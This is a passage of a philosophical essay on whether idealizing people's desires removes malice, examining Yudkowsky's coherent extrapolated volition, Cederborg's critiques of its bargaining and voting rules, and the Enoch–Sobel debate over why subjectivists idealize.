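Habryka argues that rulers do much of their harm because they need to. A dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy their loyalty and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. These are derived wants, like the burglar's wish to knock out the watchman, and they would disappear once the dictator was safe. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate the wickedness of their enemies' leaders. A person mainly needs competence, not cruelty, to rise to power, and even ruthless leaders have friends they love and want to see flourish.

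This is a good argument about harm that people do to get or keep something. It doesn't show that reflection removes malice, and Habryka doesn't claim that it always does. He grants that someone who really hated a man called Bob might keep Bob alive and torture him for ever. But he thinks such a person would be unlikely to create trillions of copies of Bob to torture too, so the good in the rest of his world would probably outweigh Bob's suffering. In the discussion below his essay, he guesses that there is about a 3 per cent chance that Putin actively prefers torture. His optimism therefore rests partly on malice being rare and partly on its being limited to a few victims.

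In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, proposes an account of where malice comes from. He suggests that a single circuit deep in the brain produces four kinds of reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether he sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about him.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
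|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy*: I enjoy my friend's happiness | *Approval*: I enjoy my friend's liking or admiration |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude*: I enjoy my enemy's suffering | *Provocation*: I enjoy picking a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls his descriptions of the rewards oversimplified. If he is right, though, people don't have a fixed amount of malice. They may enjoy someone's suffering only while they regard him as an enemy. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says our view of a person can flip rapidly, depending on which of that person's features we notice. Since people can partly control their attention, they can partly choose whom they treat as an enemy. Some take pride in feeling compassion for their enemies. An avenger who wished to forgive could practise noticing what she once liked about the man who wronged her.

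Conflicts of interest have the opposite effect. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents must choose one meal for the family. Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi. Beth makes Alice's evening worse by arguing for sushi, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and, in an extreme case, would enjoy punishing her. The sisters wouldn't quarrel if the family could afford both meals. This supports Habryka's expectation that people who have everything they need would make fewer enemies, although meeting those needs would do little to reduce the malice of an avenger whose enemy has already ruined her.

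### Why reflection might not

Byrnes's account also gives reasons to doubt that reflection would make people kinder. He thinks that when people reason about morality, they consider thoughts and endorse the ones that feel right. A principle such as preventing all suffering appeals largely because of the sympathy reward. The thought that heretics should suffer could feel right to a fanatic for a similar reason, since he sees heretics as enemies and enjoys the idea of their pain. More time to think would not make him kinder if he kept judging his principles by that feeling.

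In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes suggests that sociopaths get very weak rewards from sympathy and approval. He suggests that some of them still have a strong drive to dominate others, which he thinks has a different source. Such a person would get little pleasure from imagining themselves as kinder, so they are less likely to wish they were.

Research on schadenfreude gives reason to doubt that comfort would remove malice. According to Emory Magazine, the psychologists Philippe Rochat, Scott Lilienfeld and Shensheng Wang trace schadenfreude to three concerns: self-evaluation, group membership and justice. Someone who felt secure about himself might stop enjoying a rival's failures. But the avenger and the fanatic are concerned with justice, and feeling more secure might not change what they think their victims deserve.

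Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety and the methods of philosophy, says that morality is largely a *status game*, in which people adopt values that win them respect. They seldom admit this, because admitting it would lower their status. Dai doubts that people choose their values mainly by thinking carefully about them. If he is right, the effect of growing up farther together depends on what people admire. To win respect, the hater might learn to forgive his neighbours, and eventually mean it, in a village that admires mercy, but he might become crueller in one that admires toughness.

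Yudkowsky's clauses could correct some of this. A man who discovered he hated heretics only to impress his congregation might be as embarrassed as the campaigner against green shoes. But people can also come to sincerely hold a value they first adopted for show, and such a person could learn where his hatred came from and still think it justified.

Althaus worries most about people who approve of their malice and about fanatical ideologies, because both resist change. Fanatics often believe that they must not question their ideology and that doubters are evil, so a fanatic may regard a version of himself who lost his faith after reflection as corrupted, not improved. Althaus mentions a pilot survey in which 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. A pilot survey can't establish how common this view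 is, and tentative agreement with a startling statement is much weaker than a settled wish. But the statement was about a world without hell, so at least some of those who agreed seem to want the punishment whether or not God has arranged it.

Habryka expects almost everyone to prefer true beliefs because they are so useful, and thinks that someone who knew everything would find it very hard to remain a religious zealot. In the discussion of Habryka's essay, Thane Ruthenis replied that a zealot may have come to value hell for its own sake, as part of his picture of a just world. The zealot's wish for hell could then outlast his belief in God, just as a soldier's wish to see the enemy dead can outlast the war that produced it.

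Readers who replied to *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a response to Habryka, also disagreed about hatred. One suggested that if Hitler knew everything, he would realize that his original reasons for hating Jews were false, but might still hate them because he enjoyed feeling superior. Another answered that whether he is superior is also a question of fact, so he would lose that pleasure too if he faced the truth. This argument seems right about someone who needs to believe that he is better than his victims, but it doesn't apply to a sadist who simply enjoys their pain.

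Another reader in that discussion guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when not under pressure, and suggested judging a person's idealized wants by subtracting one from the other. Even if the guess is accurate, the subtraction would miss the avenger, who may have a lot of empathy and very little sadism and still want one man to suffer.

Hatred may also give a person a reason to resist becoming kinder. One of Habryka's critics imagined a man so obsessed with hurting Bob that no amount of pain is enough. Habryka answered that this looks more like a dysfunctional loop than something a person would endorse. The critic agreed that some haters would be glad to be cured, but argued that a man with a strong enough urge to hurt Bob would realize on reflection that giving up his hatred would lessen Bob's suffering, and would therefore try to reflect in a way that protected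 it. Yudkowsky's procedure would treat haters who want a cure as it treats Fred. But it also lets people decide which of their desires to include, so a man who wanted above all to keep Bob in pain could ask for his hatred to be included.

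## Extrapolating humanity's volition when some people want to harm others

Even if the man who hates Bob kept his hatred in his own extrapolated volition, the AI would also have to consider Bob and everybody else. Under Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), it would act only where people's extrapolated volitions agree. Depending on how the AI measures agreement, malice could then survive in some individuals' extrapolated volitions without affecting what the AI does.

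### Agreement and blocking

An AI that followed CEV would leave many questions for people to decide. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might disagree about the best pizza toppings. The AI following CEV would protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

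In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement on a wish increases when more people share it, feel it more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind it. Agreement decreases when people oppose the wish, though muddled opposition counts for less. He thought a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one.

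He gives no formula, but a simple example shows how this could protect victims. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 are heretics, and that each opposes the heretics' suffering with a strength of 100. Each fanatic supports it with a strength of 30, and everyone else is indifferent. Suppose also that each point of opposition cancels two points of support, to make blocking easier.

| Fanatics | Support | Opposition | Plain balance | Balance if opposition counts double |
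|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,000 | +200 | −800 |
| 70 | 2,100 | 1,000 | +1,100 | +100 |

With a plain sum, 34 fanatics are enough to have the heretics tortured, or 67 if opposition counts double. The heretics are therefore safer than they would be under Hare's or Railton's method, but a large enough crowd can still outweigh them unless some bystanders object. If the other 20 people in the bottom row each objected with a strength of 10, the balance would fall from +100 to −300.

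Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. This difference grows as the AI extrapolates people further from what they are now. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if people would be horrified by some form of cruelty after centuries of reflection, the AI could count their horror against that cruelty now. It would give much less weight to a taste for cruelty that appeared only after centuries.

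### Whether hatreds cancel out

Yudkowsky thought love had an advantage over hatred when an AI combined people's wishes. He wrote that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and that these hatreds cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up, like the photons in a laser.

The argument works for enemies who hate each other, because each side opposes what the other wants, but it works less well when they share a victim. Two religions may be bitterly opposed yet both want atheists to suffer. If each supplied 20 of the fanatics in the top row of the table, their hatred of atheists would add up just as love does. A small group that many people despise has few members to object on its own behalf, so it needs a good number of Gandhis outside the group to object as well.

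Yudkowsky also expected people to agree more if they knew more, since some disputes rest on different guesses about facts. Philosophical arguments might also bring them closer to agreement. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, survey arguments that natural selection gave people certain values regardless of whether those values are correct. One of these arguments is against the belief in retribution, and another is against egoism but not universal benevolence. If both succeeded, a well-informed fanatic might stop believing that heretics deserve to suffer. But the argument against retribution might not change a sadist, who doesn't claim that his victims deserve anything, and other versions apply to all moral values, including kindness. Dale and Saad doubt that developers should align AI with human preferences at all, partly because humanity includes sociopaths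 and sadists.

### Rules that humanity could rewrite

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky took the rules about agreement out of the AI's basic starting design. He had realized that he was describing both a pleasant world in which people might live under CEV and an *initial dynamic*, the procedure an AI would run first to find out what procedure humanity wanted instead. He now thought the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the pleasant world.

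His reason was that if changes were easy to block, people could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. A rule that every change requires a compromise would also apply to removing that rule. He therefore wanted it to be possible to rewrite the whole procedure if agreement was strong enough. The rules might still appear in the starting design, but only if they didn't hinder such changes.

Letting a strong agreement rewrite the procedure is sensible if the danger is that the programmers made a mistake. It is worse for the heretics, who are safe only while opposition counts double. A majority that can't defeat them under that rule might be able to replace it. How likely this is depends on how strong the agreement has to be, and Yudkowsky doesn't give a figure.

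### If only one person in five is kind

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were kind, or would become kind when the AI extrapolated them. Ordinary selfishness would stop the others from voting for their own misery. But they might support a rule that let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create and torture innocent minds. The majority would lose nothing under this rule. They might also take away the kind minority's votes, or make sure they grew up to be selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility".

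Most people in this majority need not be malicious. They may simply dislike restrictions on their computers, and a few sadists would exploit the lack of them. So even if idealization removed malice from almost everyone, other people's indifference could leave the remaining sadists free to create victims.

Making the rule easy to block would help if the majority didn't care much about it. Suppose 80 people each support the rule with a strength of 5, for a total of 400, and 20 kind people each oppose it with a strength of 30. Their opposition totals 600, or 1,200 when counted double, so the rule fails. If the 80 people each supported it with a strength of 20, their support would total 1,600 and the rule would pass. Arbital describes a case like this, in which 90 per cent of people enjoy being the "God-Emperors" of created slaves so much that they override even a minority that objects strongly.

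Refusing to adopt the rule would not be enough to protect the victims either, because people with powerful computers could still create them. The kind minority would need the AI to intervene. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and stopping a torturer would presumably count as prevention.

The victims have no say, because they don't exist when the AI extrapolates humanity's volition. Animals have no say either. Arbital defends extrapolating only living human beings, including infants and members of uncontacted tribes. If animals matter as much as some people think, the extrapolated humans can decide to protect them. If the AI extrapolated animals too, they might want something dreadful, such as to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. People who don't care about animals might also think it unfair to build in that concern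 from the start, rather than requiring those who do care to use some of their own influence on it.

Relying on other people to spend influence on a victim's behalf seems adequate for animals if, as Arbital predicts, few people would gain much from hurting them. A small but determined minority could then prevent the harm. This reliance is riskier for minds that a sadist creates in order to hurt them, because he cares a great deal about the outcome and they have no other protection.

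### Why Yudkowsky would not build in rights

The programmers could write a ban on torture into the AI before it consulted anyone. Yudkowsky refused to do this, although he admitted that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things. A reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that a right can be inalienable "regardless of what anyone thinks", but an AI can only learn of it from people who believe in it. He argued that if most of humanity would not share that belief even after extrapolation, programmers who imposed it would be taking over the world.

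In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky tests his proposal to extrapolate the volition of all humanity by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are writing the AI. He would not want them to build in their own moral rules, however sincerely they held them. He would tell them to extrapolate everyone's volition, in case they were wrong about something fundamental. Since they would give him the same advice, he thinks he should follow it. He guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

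The argument is strongest against a long and detailed list of rights. A programmer who is unsure about seven of the ten rights on his list may still be sure that nobody should create people in order to torture them. Yudkowsky would answer that the terrorists are sure of their beliefs too. He expected humanity to add its own bill of rights once the AI had worked out what people wanted, but this would not happen in the case that worried him, where most people turn out not to care.

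Rovner preferred an AI that didn't let people impose their wishes on each other. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. An individual procedure might protect an avenger's enemy by keeping the two apart, but it wouldn't protect minds that a sadist created in his own part of the universe unless they counted as individuals from the moment he made them.

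### The judge and the off switch

Yudkowsky would let the programmers reject the result but not steer it. Before the AI acted irrevocably, they could shut it down themselves or appoint a *Last Judge*, an unusually tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

The judge gives only a single answer, so he has little power to design the future to suit himself, but he may still reject a good future. Yudkowsky compares him to an American of 1800 who sees the year 2000. Even many abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have doubted abolition if it led to them. The judge would have to distinguish such shock from horror at real cruelty. He would also have to notice the cruelty, and a summary of the whole future might make it easy to miss a billion minds being tortured on a private computer.

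If the judge said no, the programmers could try another way of working out what humanity wants, such as extrapolating an idealized typical human being, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. Yudkowsky would allow them at least three tries, but said that anyone who needed more than three was incompetent. He worried that they could keep generating results until they got one they liked. Choosing among three results gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), and choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits.

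### A second opinion from the contributors

Arbital later described a more elaborate check for the case in which most people turn out to be what it calls "selfish bastards". It works as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out their CEV. It ignores any worries they have about the check itself, so that the check can't influence what they want.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. If they vote yes, the AI acts on it.
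3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's volitions and welfare.
4. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down safely.

When the contributors vote on everyone's CEV, the AI also removes any thought that the fallback might suit them better, so they decide only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

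Arbital calls the fallback poetic justice. Someone who would disregard others if he had the power can't easily complain when people with power disregard that part of him. This answers his complaint about fairness, but it doesn't settle whether it is legitimate to define an ideal in a way that filters out such people.

The fallback would exclude a sadist who would do as he pleased if nobody could stop him, but it might not exclude a fanatic. A fanatic might carefully extrapolate the heretics' volitions because he expects them to come to see that they deserve to suffer. If he also believes that suffering will purify them, he cares about their welfare as he understands it. An avenger might take into account everyone's wishes except one man's, and Arbital doesn't settle whether that exception is enough for the AI to discard her wish for revenge. The check also relies on the contributors, who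 would approve the outcome that Yudkowsky feared if they shared the majority's indifference to created minds.

### Bargaining under the threat of a lottery

Arbital suggested that people's extrapolated volitions could bargain in a parliament, much as crazy88 imagined for different versions of one person. Bostrom first proposed the idea in 2009 for someone unsure which moral theory is true. Delegates for each theory negotiate over what the person should do. They must act as though a lottery would decide the vote, with even a theory with few delegates having some chance of winning, so large factions have a reason to compromise with small ones.

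Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found that this arrangement gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Unlike moral theories, which rarely require other theories to suffer, some people want others to suffer, and the rest would give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of being in their power.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky put figures on the problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99 per cent all want heaven. If heaven is worth 1 to them and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

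0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would therefore accept any deal worth more than −0.01 to them, including one that left them with nothing while the 1 per cent controlled all the resources.

These people's desire to cause harm makes the lottery much worse for the others than greed would. If the 1 per cent only wanted to keep everything for themselves and leave the others with nothing, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to the others, who would give up at most 0.01 to avoid it. To avoid the chance of hell, they would give up as much as 1.01, about a hundred times more.

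| People who want hell | Value of hell to the others | Value of the lottery to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 |
| 1% | −100 | 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 |
| 1% | −1,000 | 0.99 − 10.00 = −9.01 |
| 0.1% | −1,000 | 0.999 − 1.000 = −0.001 |

People can demand more if they want to do more harm, so a smaller group can make up for its size by wanting something worse. An AI far cleverer than us could probably think of things much worse than anything in the table.

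These figures are the worst deals that the others would accept, and they might get better ones, depending on what the 1 per cent want. If the 1 per cent want exactly the reverse of what everyone else wants, only one deal is possible, because they would reject anything worth more than −0.01 to the others and the others would reject anything worth less. If the 1 per cent also want palaces and long lives, the others could offer them those in exchange for a better deal.

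Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who want heretics to suffer as much as possible. They would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a near certainty of a lesser one, and the heretics' delegates would agree. Under the lesser punishment, the AI might still create a million billion minds for each heretic, designed so that he cared about them as much as possible, and torture them for a million billion years of experience. A heretic who felt sympathy for nobody would lose far less, so the kindest people would be the easiest to threaten.

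The delegates bargain as though the AI will decide the vote by lottery, but no lottery takes place. The 99 per cent would therefore give up almost everything to avoid a danger that their delegates believe in only because the rules require it.

Nobody knows whether 1 per cent of people would still want such a hell after extrapolation, but even 0.001 per cent of eight billion people would be 80,000. CEV ought to avoid catastrophe even if Yudkowsky was slightly too optimistic about human nature.

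Yudkowsky agreed that bargaining must not start from this lottery. He wrote that anyone who might fail to notice the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV, and that human beings of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try anyway. The suggestion to start from the lottery had been on Arbital since 2016. Cederborg takes the delay in noticing the problem as a warning that other reasonable-sounding proposals may have equally serious undiscovered faults.

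### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg proposed changing which preferences the AI counts. A preference about someone whose volition the AI extrapolates would count only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person approved of counting it. The fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics with hell, because no heretic would approve of counting a wish to send heretics there.

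All four of the people who want harm would lose their influence over their victims. The hater's mistake about the well would no longer matter to the families, and it would no longer matter whether the avenger's grievance was true. The AI would not have to decide whether their wants were malicious or derived. A burglar's wish to have a watchman knocked unconscious would also be excluded, because it isn't concern for the watchman.

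The AI would still have to decide what a preference is about. If a woman wants a violent man locked up, her wish is about him, and he will probably not approve of it. The rule seems to exclude her wish, unless the AI interprets it as a wish for her own safety. An avenger might say that she only wants to live in a just world, and that a just world requires her enemy's suffering. The fanatic who thinks pain will purify the heretics might claim to care about their well-being. Cederborg is probably right that any common-sense reading of the terms would remove the threat of hell, but people would have a strong motive to find less obvious readings.

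Cederborg's rule has a bigger gap for minds that don't exist yet. It protects the people whom the AI extrapolates, who wouldn't include someone a sadist creates next year. If he created her to torment a living person who would pity her, the AI could count his wish as a preference about the living person. But if he created her only for his own amusement, the rule as Cederborg states it would not protect her, and Yudkowsky's worry about the unkind 80 per cent would remain.

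### Majorities and one stubborn man

Removing the lottery would take away the haters' advantage, but it could leave minorities defenceless. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers an AI that always chooses an option if it would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant for the other 49 per cent to suffer as much as possible. That option would win every vote, so the AI would choose it, however much the 49 per cent objected. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war over it, but an all-powerful AI could carry out the persecution at no risk to them. The lottery would restrain this majority, who would not want to risk a 49 per cent chance of losing, but it would also restore the power of the 1 per cent.

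An AI could instead add up how much everyone likes each option. To stop people from gaining influence by having stronger feelings, it could first rescale everyone's scores to have the same *variance* (how widely a person's scores are spread). Cederborg points out that this would favour a man called Bob, who wants one exact outcome and regards all others as equally worthless.

Suppose there are *n* options, and each person's scores are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary person who finds half the options good and half bad then scores them +1 and −1, a difference of 2. Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to everything else. His scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so rescaling puts his favourite about √*n* ahead of the rest. With a million options, the gap is 1,000, enough to outvote nearly 500 ordinary people who all oppose him. With 10²² options, he could outvote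 nearly 50 billion. Bob need not be malicious, but he would get his favourite outcome even if it involved everyone's suffering.

Cederborg thinks these examples all arise because each AI does what a group wants and gives no individual a special say over wishes that concern him. To show that malice isn't essential, he imagines a man called Dave who likes cracking his knuckles. Everybody else wants the AI to make Dave stop liking it, and nobody has any views about his right to be left alone. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave. Cederborg concludes that no AI of this kind can give each person a meaningful say over wishes that concern him.

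This conclusion comes partly from how he defines the AI. A group could agree to give each member such a say, and an AI that did what the group wanted would then leave Dave alone. But Dave would be protected only as long as the group wanted him to be.

### Allowing only changes that harm nobody

Another possible remedy is to let the delegates bargain only over *Pareto improvements*, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Nobody could then threaten anyone with hell. In the discussion below Cederborg's essay, a reader imagines nine heretics and one fanatic dividing twenty new cakes. Each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, which is unfair but involves no torture. The fanatic gains one unit of satisfaction for each cake he receives and loses one for each cake a heretic receives, so he still gains 11 − 9 = 2 overall.

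Cederborg replies that no compensation would satisfy some people. He imagines a different Bob, who thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. This Bob considers an AI that neglects the duty unethical, and he would rather have no powerful AI than let an unethical one decide humanity's future. No number of cakes would change his mind. If the AI punishes heretics, it makes them worse off, and if it doesn't, it makes Bob worse off by his own standards. One such Bob and one heretic among billions of people would therefore be enough to leave the AI with no option that makes nobody worse off.

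The reader suspected that extrapolation might change Bob's mind, since Bob might find that his views were incoherent or that heresy did not exist. Cederborg answered that a single direct conviction with no reasoning behind it would be hard to dislodge, and that extrapolation would have to change everyone who shared it. The reader estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements, and considered this high enough to justify more research.

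People can cause this deadlock without malice. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once pulled down an old temple and used its stones for a newer one, which later fell into ruin. Intef thinks a good AI must use the stones to rebuild the old temple, and Ahmose thinks it must rebuild the newer one. Most people would be happy with either temple, but if both men have a veto, the AI can satisfy neither of them. Letting people easily block the AI protects victims by making it hard for the AI to act, but an absolute veto could stop it from helping anyone.

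The reader then suggested excluding any wish for someone else to be unhappy. Cederborg objected that a fanatic might want heretics to undergo a particular treatment simply because he thinks the universe would be better arranged that way, whether or not they suffered. The rule would allow his wish even though the heretics might find the treatment unbearable. Any list of forbidden kinds of wish would probably miss some harmful ones.

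Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, questioned whether developers would ever build such an AI. He thinks they are more likely to build one that follows instructions, partly because they would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that an obedient AI might later help people build one that follows CEV, and that those people might have little time to examine the design. Arbital recommends against making CEV the goal of a first advanced AI, and suggests that people could agree in advance to attempt it with their second.

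## Whether the removal of malice may be written into the ideal

Some malicious desires remain even when a person knows the facts, imagines vividly and is consistent, and voting rules protect victims only if someone designs them correctly. A theorist who wants a firmer guarantee can require the idealized person to be compassionate or impartial. Firth's disinterested observer and the fallback in Arbital's check both rely on such requirements.

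A strict enough requirement is guaranteed to remove malice, just as a rule that juries must acquit is guaranteed to produce acquittals. But those acquittals wouldn't be evidence that the defendants were innocent, and a theorist who requires compassion needs a reason for choosing it over, say, religious zeal. Conditions that look harmless, such as full information, need a reason too. David Enoch, who raised the objection about shmagents, made this demand for reasons into a general challenge to idealization.

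### Why anyone improves a watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, began with a case in which improving the conditions obviously makes sense. Someone who wants to know the time looks at her watch, and she can trust it more if she has charged the battery and had the mechanism cleaned. His target includes *subjectivists*, who hold that things are good for a person because of that person's desires. As Sobel sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

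1. Charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. A watch in good order is more likely to show what time it really is.
2. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and this reason for charging the battery would be gone.
3. Subjectivists think that desires determine what is good for a person, as the reading determines the time in step 2.
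4. They therefore can't say that a person should be well informed so that she is more likely to want what is really good.
5. They need some other reason to prefer idealized desires, because the thoughts that make subjectivism attractive favour the desires people actually have.
6. The other reasons that subjectivists have given fail, with one exception.
7. Apart from that exception, idealization is an ad hoc repair to a theory that gives the wrong answers without it.

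Suppose a theorist requires the idealized person to be compassionate because she finds the fanatic's wish that heretics suffer horrible. If their suffering is bad whatever anyone wants, compassion may help the fanatic notice this. But if nothing is bad until an idealized person objects to it, there is nothing yet for him to notice, and the theorist has merely built the answer she wanted into the ideal.

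### The answers Enoch considers

One answer is that idealization gives the right results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but argues that many theories could give the same results, so we need some other reason to accept this one. For example, we could define a person's good as whatever he would want after taking a drug that gave him the character of our favourite saint. Cruelty might never be part of anyone's good under that definition, but the definition wouldn't explain what is wrong with cruelty.

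Sobel doubts that idealizers chose their conditions to get the results they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, so anyone rigging a theory would have picked something more predictable. This is a fair defence of full information, but it doesn't help the theorist who requires compassion, since that is what someone would pick to be sure of the result.

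David Lewis suggested a different answer, based on how people justify their judgments. Someone who isn't sure whether living abroad would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully, and trusts her desire more after doing so. Enoch thinks this happens because people assume, perhaps falsely, that some things are good whatever anyone wants, and that careful imagining helps them find out which. If so, the habit shows how people think they discover value, but not that their desires create it. People may also trust a kind judge more than a cruel one, but probably because they think the kind judge sees something the cruel one misses.

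The exception in step 6 is a *revisionary* theory. Its defender admits that people ordinarily think of value as independent of desire, says that they are confused, and offers a replacement that keeps as much of the old idea as possible. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat such a theory. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession covers many of the best-known idealizers. It might also cover adding compassion to the ideal, since a reformer could say that we need a concept of value that never endorses persecution. But a fanatic could use the same argument for a concept that does endorse persecution.

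### Whether subjectivists should start from actual desires

Step 5 matters a great deal. Enoch says the better results of idealizing would be reason enough to do it if subjectivism were neutral between actual and idealized desires, but he thinks it isn't. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Both requirements seem to concern people as they are. A subjectivist who took them literally would have to say that the misinformed hater benefits when innocent families suffer.

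Sobel answers that something can suit a person before she wants it. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream already has a connection to it, and it would be strange for a traveller to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because their answers might give her new desires. A person's actual desires can also be more alien to him than his idealized ones. Fred, who hopes to stop hating, feels more at odds with his hatred than with the desires he would have if he understood himself better.

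Other philosophers have tried to keep actual desires and still avoid the worst results. Donald Hubin counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information only to work out how to get it. He would ignore the burglar's wish to hurt the watchman but would count the sadist's wish to hurt anyone. Robert Noggle favours desires with which the person identifies, so he could set aside the hatred that Fred is ashamed of, but not the hatred of a man who is proud of it. Enoch replies that both must explain why some desires count and others don't, just as idealizers must.

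### Sobel's own reason for idealizing

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the obvious reason for giving people information. Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They do this so that she knows what each flavour tastes like, not to match some earlier fact about which one she ought to prefer. They can run the test without anyone knowing which answer the designer hoped for.

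In the same way, Sobel argues, information gives a person an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. If her desire for the option would disappear once she had this forecast, it was in a sense a desire for what she wrongly imagined the option to be, not for the option itself. Subjectivists think that what matters is whether a person wants something, so their own view gives them a reason to ask whether that thing is really what she wants.

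This explains well why the hater's wish shouldn't count. He wanted poisoners to suffer, and the families aren't poisoners. But the sadist knows what suffering is like and wants it for what it is, so by Sobel's standard his desire is as truly for its object as a love of pineapple is. The same is true of the fanatic's desire, if he knows what the heretics believe and what burning does to them.

Sobel's reason therefore doesn't justify adding compassion, just as experimenters who may rinse the tasters' mouths may not put sugar on their tongues. A theorist could reply that a man needs compassion to imagine his victim's pain accurately. That seems doubtful, given how carefully some sadists attend to pain. Even if it were true, Sobel's reason would require the fanatic to feel compassion only while he was learning what the pain was like, not when he later decided what he wanted.

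Sobel mentions a second reason, in the spirit of Hume. On this view, the role of reason is to find out what is true, so desires formed with complete and accurate information are as rational as desires can be. Sobel sets this reason aside because many idealizers ask for less than complete information. Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine accurately. The Humean reason also wouldn't count against the sadist, whose desire doesn't rest on a mistake.

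Enoch was not persuaded. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starts again from the fact that philosophers who tie value to our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. A critic could press this against Sobel, who accepts that misinformed people have desires in the ordinary sense. If desires create value, it isn't obvious why a desire based on a mistake about its object should create less. A father may love his son partly because he overrates the boy's talents, but few people would say that the boy's success therefore matters less to the father's good. The hater is an easier case, because he himself would say that he had wanted the wrong people to suffer.

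Enoch (2018) continued the exchange in *David Sobel, From Valuing To Value*, a review of Sobel's book-length defence of subjectivism. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how many different purposes idealization can serve in such a theory. In his view, subjectivism itself requires idealized attitudes, though not the ones most subjectivists choose.

### Colours and the possibility of error

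Another way to answer Enoch is by comparison with colour. Suppose a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people. We can still say that it has to look red in daylight to someone with normal eyesight, and ignore how it looks under a green lamp. So a property can depend on our responses even if some of them don't count.

The comparison with color blindness is less helpful to someone who wants to exclude the fanatic as an abnormal observer. A man who can't tell red from green misses a difference that others see, and they can prove it to him by sorting tomatoes while he looks away. The fanatic can tell a suffering heretic from a comfortable one as well as anyone. He reacts differently to what he sees, and to call his reaction defective we need a standard for reactions, which the comparison doesn't provide.

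A subjectivist can also question Enoch's explanation of why people reflect. Perhaps they assume only that they can be wrong about value, not that value is independent of everyone's desires. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) defends idealization on these grounds. If something is wrong for me simply because I disapprove of it, I can never be mistaken, so I have nothing to learn from reflection and can make no moral progress. This is a good reason to distinguish what people want now from what is valuable, but it doesn't tell us which wants are mistakes. The fanatic can agree that some of his wants are mistaken and think that the mistakes are his remaining moments of pity.

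### Three ways to deal with the fanatic

A theorist could idealize the fanatic under *neutral conditions*, such as information and sound reasoning, which anyone could accept whatever their values. She could add *moral conditions*, such as compassion. Or she could use *truth-tracking conditions*, which help people recognize values that don't depend on what anyone wants.

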